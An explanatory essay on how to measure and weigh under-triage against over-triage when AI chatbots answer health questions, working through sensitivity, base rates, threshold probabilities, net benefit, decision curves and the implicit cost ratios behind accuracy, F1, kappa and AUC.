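# Weighing false reassurance against false alarm in AI health answers

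## Two ways a health answer can be wrong

Many of the health questions people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT are about whether a symptom needs a doctor. A wrong answer can tell a sick person not to worry or send a well person to hospital. Medical tests and screening programmes have long produced the same two kinds of error, and medical researchers have developed methods for weighing one against the other.

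Suppose someone writes that their left calf has been sore and slightly swollen since a long flight two days ago but they otherwise feel fine, and asks whether to do anything. The cause could be a strained muscle or a blood clot in a deep vein, so a doctor would normally want to examine the leg within a day or so. One wrong answer attributes the soreness to a strain and recommends two weeks of rest. If there is a clot, it goes untreated, and a piece can break off and block an artery in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism), which can kill. Another wrong answer tells the person to call an ambulance. This frightens them, keeps them in a waiting room for hours and, in the United States, probably leaves them with a large bill. It also takes up emergency department staff time that another patient may need more.

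A lawsuit already alleges the first of these outcomes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, a man in Florida has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism.

A *false reassurance* advises less care than the person needs, and a *false alarm* advises more. When the only choice is whether to seek care, statisticians call these a false negative and a false positive. Some studies judge answers by what the person turned out to have, and others by the level of urgency that doctors assign to the person's message. The two methods can disagree. If a sore calf turns out to be a strain, the visit to the doctor was unnecessary in hindsight, but the advice to go was sound given what the message contained. Studies that use doctors' urgency levels usually call the errors *under-triage*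 and *over-triage*, meaning a level lower or higher than the doctors' label.

OpenAI's latest count, given in July in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), is more than 300 million people a week asking health questions. That is up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the daily number that month at more than 40 million. These counts cover every sort of health question, including lab results and exercise routines, so they overstate the number of people deciding whether to see a doctor. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) give somewhat narrower figures in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey from June. It found that 25% of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

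### Counting the errors

The basic measures all come from one table of counts. In an invented example, 1,000 people describe a symptom, 50 of them have a serious condition, and a system advises each person either to seek care or to stay home.

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised to seek care | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Advised to stay home | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

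*Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom the system sends to care, here 45 of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of well people whom it leaves at home, 760 of 950, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of well people whom it sends to care, 190 of 950, or 20%. Readers can easily confuse this rate with the share of people sent to care who are well, which is 190 of 235, or 81%.

The gap between 20% and 81% comes from the *base rate*, the share of people asking who have the serious condition. In the table it is 5%, and about one in five of the people sent to care is ill. If the base rate is 0.5% and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 50 of every 10,000 people are ill. The system still catches 45 of them, but it also sends 1,990 well people to care. Only about one in 45 of those sent is ill, even though the system is just as good at telling sick people from well ones.

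Sensitivity and specificity describe a system at one setting. Many diagnostic models estimate each person's risk and recommend care to everyone above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off means the system misses fewer ill people but alarms more well ones. The sensitivity and false-alarm rate at a given cut-off are the system's *operating point*. The best cut-off depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm. Decision theorists set it using a threshold probability, the chance of serious illness above which advising care is worthwhile.

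Two other properties describe the risk estimates themselves and don't depend on the cut-off. *Discrimination* is how well the system ranks sicker people above healthier ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen well person, which is 50% for guesswork and 100% for a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens, so that about one in ten of the people given a 10% risk is ill. A system can have either property without the other. Halving all of a good model's estimates would leave the ranking unchanged but ruin the calibration. A system that gave everyone in the table a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell anyone apart.

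A chatbot usually gives advice without stating the risk as a number. When it sends too many well people to hospital, the reader cannot tell whether the underlying model overestimates the risk or estimates it correctly but applies a very low cut-off, and these faults need different remedies.

### Four levels of urgency

Health advice has more than two levels of urgency. For *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 914 health messages and short written cases (vignettes) and sorted them on a four-level scale from Ramaswamy and colleagues' 2026 test of ChatGPT Health. Zhou and Li (2026) use a nearly identical scale in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* and give typical signs for each level.

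| Level | Advice in AcuityBench | Nearest label in Zhou and Li | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home | Self-care | Mild, routine or already evaluated problems |
| B | See a doctor within weeks | Schedule visit | Persistent symptoms, medication renewals, non-urgent abnormal results |
| C | See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | Urgent clinician review | Worsening pain, signs of infection, concerning new symptoms |
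| D | Go to the emergency department now | Emergency referral | Severe chest pain, stroke-like symptoms, collapse |

The sore calf clearly belongs at C, but many messages have no such clear level. Twenty emergency physicians labelled most of the AcuityBench cases, with five physicians per case, and they could mark two neighbouring levels as equally defensible. Even so, their ratings varied so widely on 217 of the 667 cases they labelled and kept that Linzmayer and colleagues classed those cases as ambiguous. About a third of these messages therefore had no agreed right answer to judge a model against.

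Scoring also requires turning a model's answer into a level. The simple method is forced choice, in which the prompt lists the four levels and the model must return one letter. This makes scoring easy, but almost nobody uses a chatbot that way. Alternatively, the model answers as it would answer a user, and a judge, usually another language model, reads the text and decides which level it conveys. Linzmayer and colleagues used both methods for every case, collecting five answers with each. They took the most common level among the five and settled ties in favour of the more urgent one, which tilts the scores slightly towards caution.

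Their judge was GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, working from a written rubric. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 132 answers themselves. They agreed with each other on 73.3% of the answers, and the judge agreed with the human labels on 74.8% to 83.8%, so it is about as reliable as a person. But even with a shared rubric, which ordinary users don't have, the two researchers read different levels of urgency into the same text about a quarter of the time.

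The two methods give quite different results. Across twelve models, when the forced choice and the chat answer to the same case disagreed, the chat answer was the less urgent one 91% of the time. In emergencies, chat answers often opened with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor or going to urgent care, and listed the signs that call for an emergency department only further down. A single letter cannot record whether this is under-triage, because that depends on the reader. Someone who reads to the end and recognises their own symptoms in the list gets the right advice, but someone who stops after the first paragraph does not.

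Much of the theory of medical decisions, including net benefit (a score that weighs ill people correctly sent to care against well people sent needlessly), is simplest with two outcomes, so researchers often reduce the four levels to two. They can divide the levels in three places, and the choice changes the base rate, which is the share of cases that count as serious. Zhou and Li labelled 300 real messages from an online consultation site: 144 for self-care, 93 for a scheduled visit, 37 for urgent review and 26 for emergency referral. The base rate is 9% if only emergencies count as serious, 21% if urgent cases count too, and 52% if everyone who needs a clinician counts.

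The cut also ignores the size of an error and hides some errors altogether. If it sits just below the emergency level, telling a person with stroke symptoms to see a doctor tomorrow counts as the same miss as telling them to stay home, though staying home is plainly worse. Telling the person with the sore calf to rest for two weeks counts as correct, because C and A are on the same side of the cut. Linzmayer and colleagues found that most forced-choice errors were only one level off, so the position of the cut largely determines which of a model's ordinary mistakes appear in its score.

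### Screening as a model, and its limits

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find the few who may have a disease. A mammogram identifies women who should come back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and most of them turn out not to have breast cancer. Doctors accept these false alarms because follow-up tests can correct them, whereas a missed tumour may keep growing until the next screening or until it causes symptoms.

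Health questions to a chatbot have much the same shape. Very many people ask, few of them are in danger, and the answer mainly settles who gets looked at further. The share in danger is hard to pin down, but Zhou and Li deliberately favoured messages containing emergency keywords when they drew their sample, and still ended up with emergencies in only 26 of 300. (The two researchers set the final labels themselves, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

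With numbers like these, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Fierce Healthcare reports that Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters in July that the company's latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should and avoid unnecessary escalation 99% of the time. These figures, a sensitivity and a specificity, come from OpenAI's own evaluations. Suppose they are accurate, and that one in ten of the 300 million weekly askers describes a symptom and one in a thousand of those has an emergency. (Both shares are made up for illustration.) The models would then fail to send about 300 of the 30,000 people with an emergency to emergency care, and would send about 300,000 people who had no need to go. Whether OpenAI should then make its models more or less cautious depends on the *cost ratio*, the number of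 false alarms that are as bad as one false reassurance, which no measure of accuracy can determine.

Answering health questions differs substantially from screening. Chatbot users come because something is bothering them, so as a group they are probably sicker than people invited for a routine scan. Their needs are also far more mixed. A screening programme can fix one cut-off for, say, all women in their fifties, whereas a chatbot gets questions about chest pain and vitamins within the same minute. People with symptoms may also have been about to see a doctor, in which case false reassurance makes them miss care they would otherwise have had. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report from a Gallup survey in late 2025 that 14% of recent users skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what an AI tool told them. Their projection of 14 million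 US adults looks too high, because they also report that a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health information, and 14% of that quarter is about 9 million. Some of the people who skipped a visit presumably had nothing wrong with them, so not every skipped visit was an error.

A mammogram is a fixed image, but a chatbot can also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the other calf is swollen too or whether the person has become short of breath. A good question can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving a cut-off only exchanges one for the other. Such questions work less well when the person typing is not the patient. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about someone else's healthcare.

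A screening programme books the follow-up appointment, whereas a chatbot typically leaves that to the user. In a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The poll result does not separate people the AI had told to seek care from those it had told to stay home.

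## From error costs to a decision threshold and net benefit

Let *p* be the chance that the person with the sore calf has something a doctor needs to see, and count one false alarm as one unit of harm. With a cost ratio of *r*, one false reassurance is then *r* units. Advice to stay home does harm only if the person is ill, so its expected cost is *p* × *r*. Advice to see a doctor does harm only if the person is well, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Sending them is the better choice whenever

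*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. It is 16.7% for a cost ratio of 5:1, 9.1% for 10:1 and 2.0% for 50:1. At 50:1, a system should send someone to a doctor even if they are 97% likely to be fine. Conversely, a threshold of *p* implies a cost ratio of (1 − *p*)/*p*, so a doctor who acts at 10% treats a missed illness as nine times as bad as a needless visit.

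The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out this rule for treatment decisions in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the article, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi explain that the rule's harm and benefit are both differences between outcomes with and without treatment. The harm is how much worse off a well person is when treated, and the benefit is how much better off an ill person is. For the sore calf, *r* therefore covers only the harm that a prompt visit would have prevented, minus the burden of the visit. It excludes deaths from clots that would have been fatal even with treatment.

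A better treatment therefore lowers the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Its benefit equals its harm for a patient whose heart attack risk is 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

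The 1975 model assumes one possible illness with one effective treatment. A sore calf has several possible causes, so for a chatbot's answer *p* has to be the combined chance of the serious ones, and *r* has to be an average over them.

### Asking first

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third option, testing first and basing the decision on the result. This splits the single threshold in two. The doctor should do nothing below a "testing" threshold and treat straight away above a "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two.

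For a chatbot, the test can be a follow-up question. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both thresholds, which in terms of the cost ratio are:

- lower threshold = (1 − specificity) / (1 − specificity + *r* × sensitivity)
- upper threshold = specificity / (specificity + *r* × (1 − sensitivity))

Suppose a few questions about breathlessness and the other leg have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the cost ratio is 10:1. Asking them can then change the decision only if the initial risk is between the thresholds of 2.2% and 44%. Below 2.2%, even worrying answers would leave the risk under 9.1%, and above 44%, even reassuring answers would leave it over 9.1%. More accurate questions widen this range, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes for tests in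 general. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, it would run from 0.5% to 66%.

The zone can be very wide. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study by Boyles and colleagues, who asked clinicians online about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For an unstable hospital patient, the answers implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% risk if no test was available. If a rapid genetic test was available, testing was the best option at risks between 0.08% and 23%.

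These formulas leave out the burden of the test itself. Asking a question takes a few seconds, which hardly matters for a sore calf. Someone describing crushing chest pain is probably above the upper threshold already, and questions would delay the ambulance.

### Adding up over many people

The threshold settles one person's case, but comparing systems requires adding up the good and the harm over everyone they advise. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a way to do this in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a short note about tornado forecasts that appeared in *Science* in 1884. He assigned a profit to each correct warning and a loss to each false one, and called the average per forecast the "utility of the method". Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, identify this average as the origin of net benefit.

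Peirce's sum needs an actual figure for the profit and another for the loss, and in medicine usually nobody has either. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin needed only the ratio between them. They divided the sum by the profit and read the ratio off the threshold probability:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here TP is the number of ill people the system sends to care, FP is the number of well people it sends, *n* is the number of people it assessed, and *p* is now the threshold. The weight *p*/(1 − *p*) equals 1/*r*. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate that converts false alarms into true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is thus as good as sending seven ill people to care per 100 assessed, with no false alarms.

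In another invented example, 1,000 people consult a system and 20 of them have an emergency. The system sends 18 of the 20 to hospital, along with 147 people who do not need to go. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 15%.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Net benefit of the system | Send everyone | Send no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 16.7% | −0.0114 | −0.1760 | 0 |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 0.0033 | −0.0780 | 0 |
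| 50:1 | 2.0% | 0.0151 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 500:1 | 0.2% | 0.0177 | 0.0180 | 0 |

At 5:1, the 147 false alarms weigh as much as 29.4 true positives, and the system produces only 18. At that ratio, people would be better off if it never sent anyone. At 10:1, the same system does slightly more good than harm, and at 50:1 it is clearly useful.

The formula has no term for the two emergencies the system missed. They count all the same, because catching them would have raised the true positives from 18 to 20. Adding up the harm directly gives the same ranking. At 10:1, two misses and 147 false alarms make 167 units of harm, against 200 for sending no one and 980 for sending everyone. Dividing 167 by *r* × *n* gives 0.0167, and subtracting that from the base rate of 0.020 gives the net benefit of 0.0033. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification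 Evaluation*, prove the equivalence in general. (At 1:1 the total harm is simply the number of errors, so accuracy is the special case in which both errors cost the same.)

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against threshold probability. Sending no one gives a flat line at zero. Sending everyone gives a line that starts at the base rate, 0.020, when the threshold is zero and falls steeply, crossing zero when the threshold equals the base rate of 2%. A perfect system would give a flat line at 0.020. The example system's line starts slightly lower, at 0.018, but falls much more slowly than the line for sending everyone.

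The system's curve is the highest of the three realistic ones at thresholds between 0.24% and 10.9%, which correspond to cost ratios from about 417:1 down to about 8:1. The 8:1 limit comes from comparing the system with sending no one. The 18 emergencies it catches have to outweigh its 147 false alarms, and 147/18 is about 8.2. The 417:1 limit comes from comparing the system with sending everyone. It spares 833 well people a trip but misses two emergencies, and 833/2 is 416.5.

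The two thresholds are the proportions of people with an emergency in each group. Of the 165 people the system sends to hospital, 10.9% have an emergency, compared with 0.24% of the 835 it leaves at home. Someone whose own threshold lies between these figures has reason to follow the advice, whether it is to go to hospital or stay home. Someone with a threshold of 0.1% should go to hospital whatever the system advises, and someone with a threshold of 20% should stay home even if the system advises going.

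If the usual policy is to send everyone, it may be easier to count the needless visits a system avoids. At 10:1, each miss counts as 10 needless visits, so the example system's two misses reduce the 833 visits it avoids to a net 813 per 1,000 people. Rousson and Zumbrunn derive the same quantity differently and call it the net benefit for the untreated. They argue there is no obvious reason to count only the people who get treatment. Both measures rank systems in the same order, but a difference that is hard to see on one graph can be plain on the other.

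Vickers and colleagues insist that researchers first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds by thinking about the harms, and only then check which system is best across it. A common mistake is to take the cost ratio from the graph instead. The example system does best between 8:1 and 417:1, but that is no reason to think the right ratio is in that range.

The limits are also less certain than they look. The upper one depends on only two missed emergencies, and would have been 833:1 with one miss or 208:1 with four. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. That seems right for someone who has to choose today. But a developer who can still collect more cases should do so before relying on the upper limit, and Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals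 can help to decide whether more research is needed.

### One verdict or a movable threshold

A chatbot that only tells people to seek care or stay home has one operating point, regardless of the cost ratio of the person asking. If it gave calibrated probabilities instead, each person or hospital could apply their own threshold.

To see how useful this is, suppose the example system computes a risk for each person and the results above come from one of four possible cut-offs. The rows for the other three cut-offs are also invented.

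| Cut-off | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Net benefit at 5:1 | At 10:1 | At 50:1 | At 500:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 20 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 |
| High | 14 | 49 | 0.0042 | 0.0091 | 0.0130 | 0.0139 |
| Original | 18 | 147 | −0.0114 | 0.0033 | 0.0151 | 0.0177 |
| Low | 19 | 392 | −0.0594 | −0.0202 | 0.0112 | 0.0182 |

Each cost ratio has a different best cut-off. At 10:1, moving from the original cut-off to the high one nearly triples the net benefit, and at 5:1 the very high cut-off turns a harmful system into a useful one. The system's ability to tell sick people from well ones is the same in all four rows.

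Statisticians usually draw such a set of operating points as an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. Lowering the cut-off moves the system up and to the right. The slope of the curve is the number of points of sensitivity gained for each extra point of false-alarm rate. With 20 ill people and 980 well ones, a point of sensitivity is 0.2 of a person and a point of false-alarm rate is 9.8 people. Lowering the cut-off further is therefore worthwhile as long as *r* × 0.2 × slope exceeds 9.8, which means as long as the slope exceeds 49/*r*. In general, the best operating point is where

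slope = (odds against illness) / *r*.

The target slope is 4.9 at 10:1 and about 1 at 50:1. Moving from the high cut-off to the original one raises sensitivity by 20 points and the false-alarm rate by 10, a slope of 2. That is below the target at 10:1 but above it at 50:1, so the move is worthwhile only at 50:1, as the table also shows.

Rousson and Zumbrunn use real data to show how much a fixed cut-off can reduce net benefit. They modelled deaths from coronary heart disease within 30 years among 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, using age, sex, blood pressure and a few other measurements. When the cut-off moved with the decision threshold, the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one for thresholds from about 15% to 50%. They then fixed the cut-off at 30.6%, the value that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. As the threshold moved away from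 30.6%, the net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

A threshold of 1/(1 + *r*) is the best operating point only if the probabilities are calibrated. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model whose estimates are all ten times too low. A man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might well decline a biopsy. Someone with enough data on outcomes can fix this by trying different cut-offs and keeping the best. Flores and colleagues note that this amounts to recalibrating the model.

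Language models also have default operating points, even if no one chose them. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small, now old Meta model, classify 768 women's risk of diabetes as high or low from their records. When the prompt didn't mention error costs, the model had a sensitivity of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 51%.

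### Four levels of advice

A single threshold isn't enough to choose among more than two kinds of advice, but the underlying rule still works. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the general form, which is to assign a cost to every combination of patient state and action, weight each cost by the probability of the state, and choose the action with the lowest total. The table below applies this rule to the four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home (A) to the emergency department (D). The costs are invented, and one unit is the harm of sending someone to the emergency department who could have stayed home.

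| What the person needs | Advice A | Advice B | Advice C | Advice D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B: doctor within weeks | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D: emergency department now | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the sore calf has a 50% chance of being a strain that will heal at home, a 20% chance of being something for a routine appointment, a 25% chance of being a clot in the leg, and a 5% chance of being a clot that has already begun to reach the lungs. The expected cost is 3.95 for advice A, 2.80 for B, 0.69 for C and 0.79 for D. Seeing a doctor within a day or two (C) is therefore the best advice, narrowly ahead of going to the emergency department (D). Resting at home (A) is the worst, even though a strain is the most likely explanation. If the chance that a clot has begun to reach the lungs rose above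 about 6%, and the chance of a strain fell by the same amount, the emergency department would become the best choice.

A table like this keeps the distinctions that a two-way cut loses, but its twelve kinds of error require somebody to choose eleven ratios instead of one.

Net benefit can also be calculated for four levels. It is the amount by which the system reduces average harm compared with keeping everyone at home, divided by the harm of keeping an emergency at home, which is 50 here. With only two levels, this reduces to the ordinary formula. The system is now compared with four simple policies, each of which assigns everyone to one level. For the 300 messages that Zhou and Li labelled, telling everyone to stay home would do 1,578 units of harm under these values, and sending everyone to the emergency department would do 237. Any system tested on those messages would have to do less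 than 237 units of harm to be worth using. There is no standard version of this calculation, and Flores and colleagues leave decisions with more than two classes to future work.

### Objections to the method

Sending all 300 people to the emergency department looks good partly because the table doesn't account for crowding. Net benefit is calculated as if each decision were independent, but a hospital with limited staff may have to make one person wait in order to see another. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example can see just 100 of the 165 people sent by the low cut-off, and takes them in random order. It then sees about 11 of the 18 emergencies, and at 50:1 the net benefit drops from 0.0151 to 0.0091. The high cut-off now does better, with a net benefit of 0.0130, because it sends only 63 people, all of whom the hospital can see.

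Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, answer this objection by calculating the net benefit achievable within a given capacity. In their example of intensive care beds, the constraint also changes the best strategy. If a hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, they recover part of the lost benefit but penalize false positives in those beds more heavily. My example's random queue is close to a worst case, because in emergency departments a nurse sorts people on arrival. The harder problem is that a chatbot rarely has data on how full the nearest hospital is.

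The assessment itself is also a burden. To account for it, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people one would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. If 1,000 chatbot conversations are acceptable for finding one emergency, the subtraction is 0.001, and the example system's net benefit at 10:1 falls from 0.0033 to 0.0023. If the most anyone would accept is 300, the net benefit falls to about zero. A few minutes of typing is a small burden compared with a biopsy, but when emergencies are rare, the benefit per conversation is also small.

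People also disagree about the cost ratio, and doctors' stated thresholds can differ from those calculated from the harms. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, researchers calculated thresholds of about 2% to 3% for treating tuberculosis, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest this may be because doctors mind the harm they cause more than the harm they fail to prevent. Vickers and colleagues argue that no one can act on a risk estimate without some threshold, so the difficulty of choosing one isn't peculiar to net benefit. People can use a system without settling their disagreement if it is best across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, but if it is best in only part of that range, its value is unproven for people whose thresholds fall outside that part.

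Another reply is to average net benefit over the range, giving more weight to common preferences, as in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*. Flores and colleagues object that net benefit gives every true positive the same value. A correct referral still puts the patient through the visit, so someone who finds hospitals harder to bear gains less from it. They prefer to average the expected harm over a limited range of cost ratios. The objection is sound but matters little at low thresholds, because the two measures differ by a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the threshold, and this factor stays above 0.9 when *p* is below 10%.

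The dependence on the base rate matters much more for chatbots. If only two in 1,000 people had an emergency, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the example system would beat both simple policies only at ratios between about 83:1 and 4,200:1. At 50:1 it would go from clearly useful to slightly harmful. Test sets often contain a far higher share of emergencies than ordinary use does, so a net benefit computed directly from one can be much too high.

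The published remedy is to calculate net benefit with the real base rate, which a researcher can take from another source. Net benefit can be written as sensitivity × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × *p*/(1 − *p*). Rousson and Zumbrunn use this approach to adapt decision curves for case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many ill and well people to include. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes a similar correction by reweighting the people in the sample. Both corrections need a reasonable estimate of the real base rate, which is hard to get for chatbot users. They also assume that the system does as well on real users' cases as on test cases of the same kind. If the emergencies in a test set are textbook ones and real users describe theirs vaguely, sensitivity will fall too, and reweighting by base rate won't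 correct for that.

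## What accuracy and other single scores assume about costs

The most common score for a system that sorts cases into two groups is accuracy, the share it gets right. Nobody has to choose a cost ratio to calculate it, but it contains one all the same. Flores and colleagues show this using *regret*, the average harm per person when each false alarm counts *c* and each missed illness counts 1 − *c*, where *c* is the threshold probability. At a threshold of one half, both errors count ½. Regret is then half the error rate, so

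accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret.

They credit this result to Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012). A threshold of one half means a cost ratio of 1:1, and net benefit at that ratio is accuracy minus the share of people who are well. On any one set of cases, accuracy and net benefit at 1:1 therefore rank systems in the same order.

Suppose three systems advise the same 1,000 people, 20 of whom have an emergency, and each system makes 20 errors.

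| System | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit at 1:1 | Net benefit at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 98% | 0 | 0.0090 |
| Second | 1 | 19 | 98% | 0 | 0.0171 |
| Third (sends no one) | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

At 1:1, the first two systems have no more net benefit than the third, which never sends anyone to hospital. At 10:1, the second has nearly twice the net benefit of the first. A system that missed one emergency and raised 100 false alarms would be only 89.9% accurate, but at 10:1 it would match the first system's net benefit of 0.009.

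When emergencies are rare, a system can score well on accuracy by ignoring them, but accuracy can mislead just as badly when illness is common. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, describe a case in which everyone has a 45% to 49% chance of being sick. The most accurate policy is to call everyone healthy, which finds none of the sick people. If a miss is even 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to call everyone sick.

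Accuracy is adequate when the two errors are about equally bad, as they may be when a model answers an exam question about anatomy. It can also be adequate when one error is worse than the other. If a miss is *r* times as harmful as a false alarm, total harm is the number of errors plus (*r* − 1) times the number of misses. A system with fewer errors and no more misses than its rival therefore does less harm whenever a miss is at least as harmful as a false alarm. A reader can work out a system's net benefit at any ratio from its accuracy, its sensitivity and the base rate, but not from accuracy alone.

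### Other scores based on counts of errors

Researchers who distrust accuracy often report F1, kappa or balanced accuracy instead. The table below gives all of these for the previous section's system with a movable cut-off, which also advised 1,000 people, 20 of whom had an emergency.

| Cut-off | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send no one | 98.0% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
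| Very high | 97.0% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 74.0% |
| High | 94.5% | 0.34 | 0.32 | 82.5% |
| Original | 85.1% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 87.5% |
| Low | 60.7% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 77.5% |

Accuracy is highest when the system sends no one, F1 and kappa are highest at the very high cut-off, and balanced accuracy is highest at the original cut-off. None of these scores is highest at the high cut-off, which had the greatest net benefit at 10:1.

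*F1* combines sensitivity with the share of people sent to care who are ill. It equals twice the number of ill people sent, divided by the number sent plus the number ill. Sending one more person with a chance *p* of being ill adds 2*p* to the top on average and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. At the very high cut-off, where F1 is 0.40, the implied threshold is 20% and the cost ratio is 4:1. For the second of the three systems above, F1 is 0.66 and the ratio is about 2:1. F1 therefore gives a missed emergency less weight when the system is better, which makes no medical sense.

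*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In a test set of 20 ill and 980 well people, each miss lowers sensitivity by 1/20 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/980, so a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms. In general, the implied cost ratio is the ratio of well to ill people in the test set. On the 300 messages that Zhou and Li labelled, it would be 10.5:1 if only emergencies count as serious, 3.8:1 if urgent cases count too, and 0.9:1 if everyone who needs a clinician counts. Hand (2009) objects in *Measuring classifier performance* that people weight errors by group size for convenience, without considering how serious the errors are.

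Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also conclude that balanced accuracy works properly only if the decision threshold equals the base rate. They say the same of F1, but the table is a counterexample. At a decision threshold of 2%, which is the base rate, the original cut-off is best, yet F1 is twice as high at the very high cut-off.

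*Kappa* measures how far agreement with the reference labels exceeds what chance would produce. For ordered levels of urgency, researchers often use *quadratic weighted kappa*, in which an error of one level counts 1, two levels 4 and three levels 9. The direction of the error doesn't matter, so telling someone with an emergency to stay home counts 9, the same as sending someone with a mild cold to the emergency department.

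Suppose one system labels Zhou and Li's 300 messages correctly except that it tells 20 of the 26 people with emergencies to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A second system makes only the opposite mistake, sending 20 of the 37 urgent cases to the emergency department. Their quadratic weighted kappas are nearly equal, at 0.96 and 0.97, but under the invented cost table in the previous section, the first system does 200 units of harm and the second does 10.

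### Scores that average over many cost ratios

Other scores use a model's risk estimates and do not depend on a single cut-off. The best known is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the measure of discrimination described in the first section. Hand proved that AUC can also be written as an average of the harm done at many cost ratios, assuming the best cut-off for each, even though it appears to involve no costs. The weight on each ratio depends on the model's own estimates. If a calibrated model gives 30% of people a risk of about 1%, 30% of the weight falls on cost ratios of about 99:1.

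If the system with a movable cut-off gives everyone between two neighbouring cut-offs the average risk of that group, its AUC is 0.92. The system gives 835 of the 1,000 people an estimate below 0.5%, so 84% of the AUC's weight falls on cost ratios above 200:1. For a rival system with different estimates, the weights would be different. Hand compares this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on each person's height.

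Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that AUC is coherent as a measure of ranking, and that Hand's result depends on the overly optimistic assumption that people always choose the best cut-off. They derive AUC instead from a user who sets the cut-off at the score of a randomly chosen case. That makes the weights the same for every model, but such a user ignores how bad each kind of error is and would do badly even with a perfect ranking. Their first point seems stronger. AUC is a good measure of discrimination, and Hand's objection matters when someone uses it to decide which system would do the least harm.

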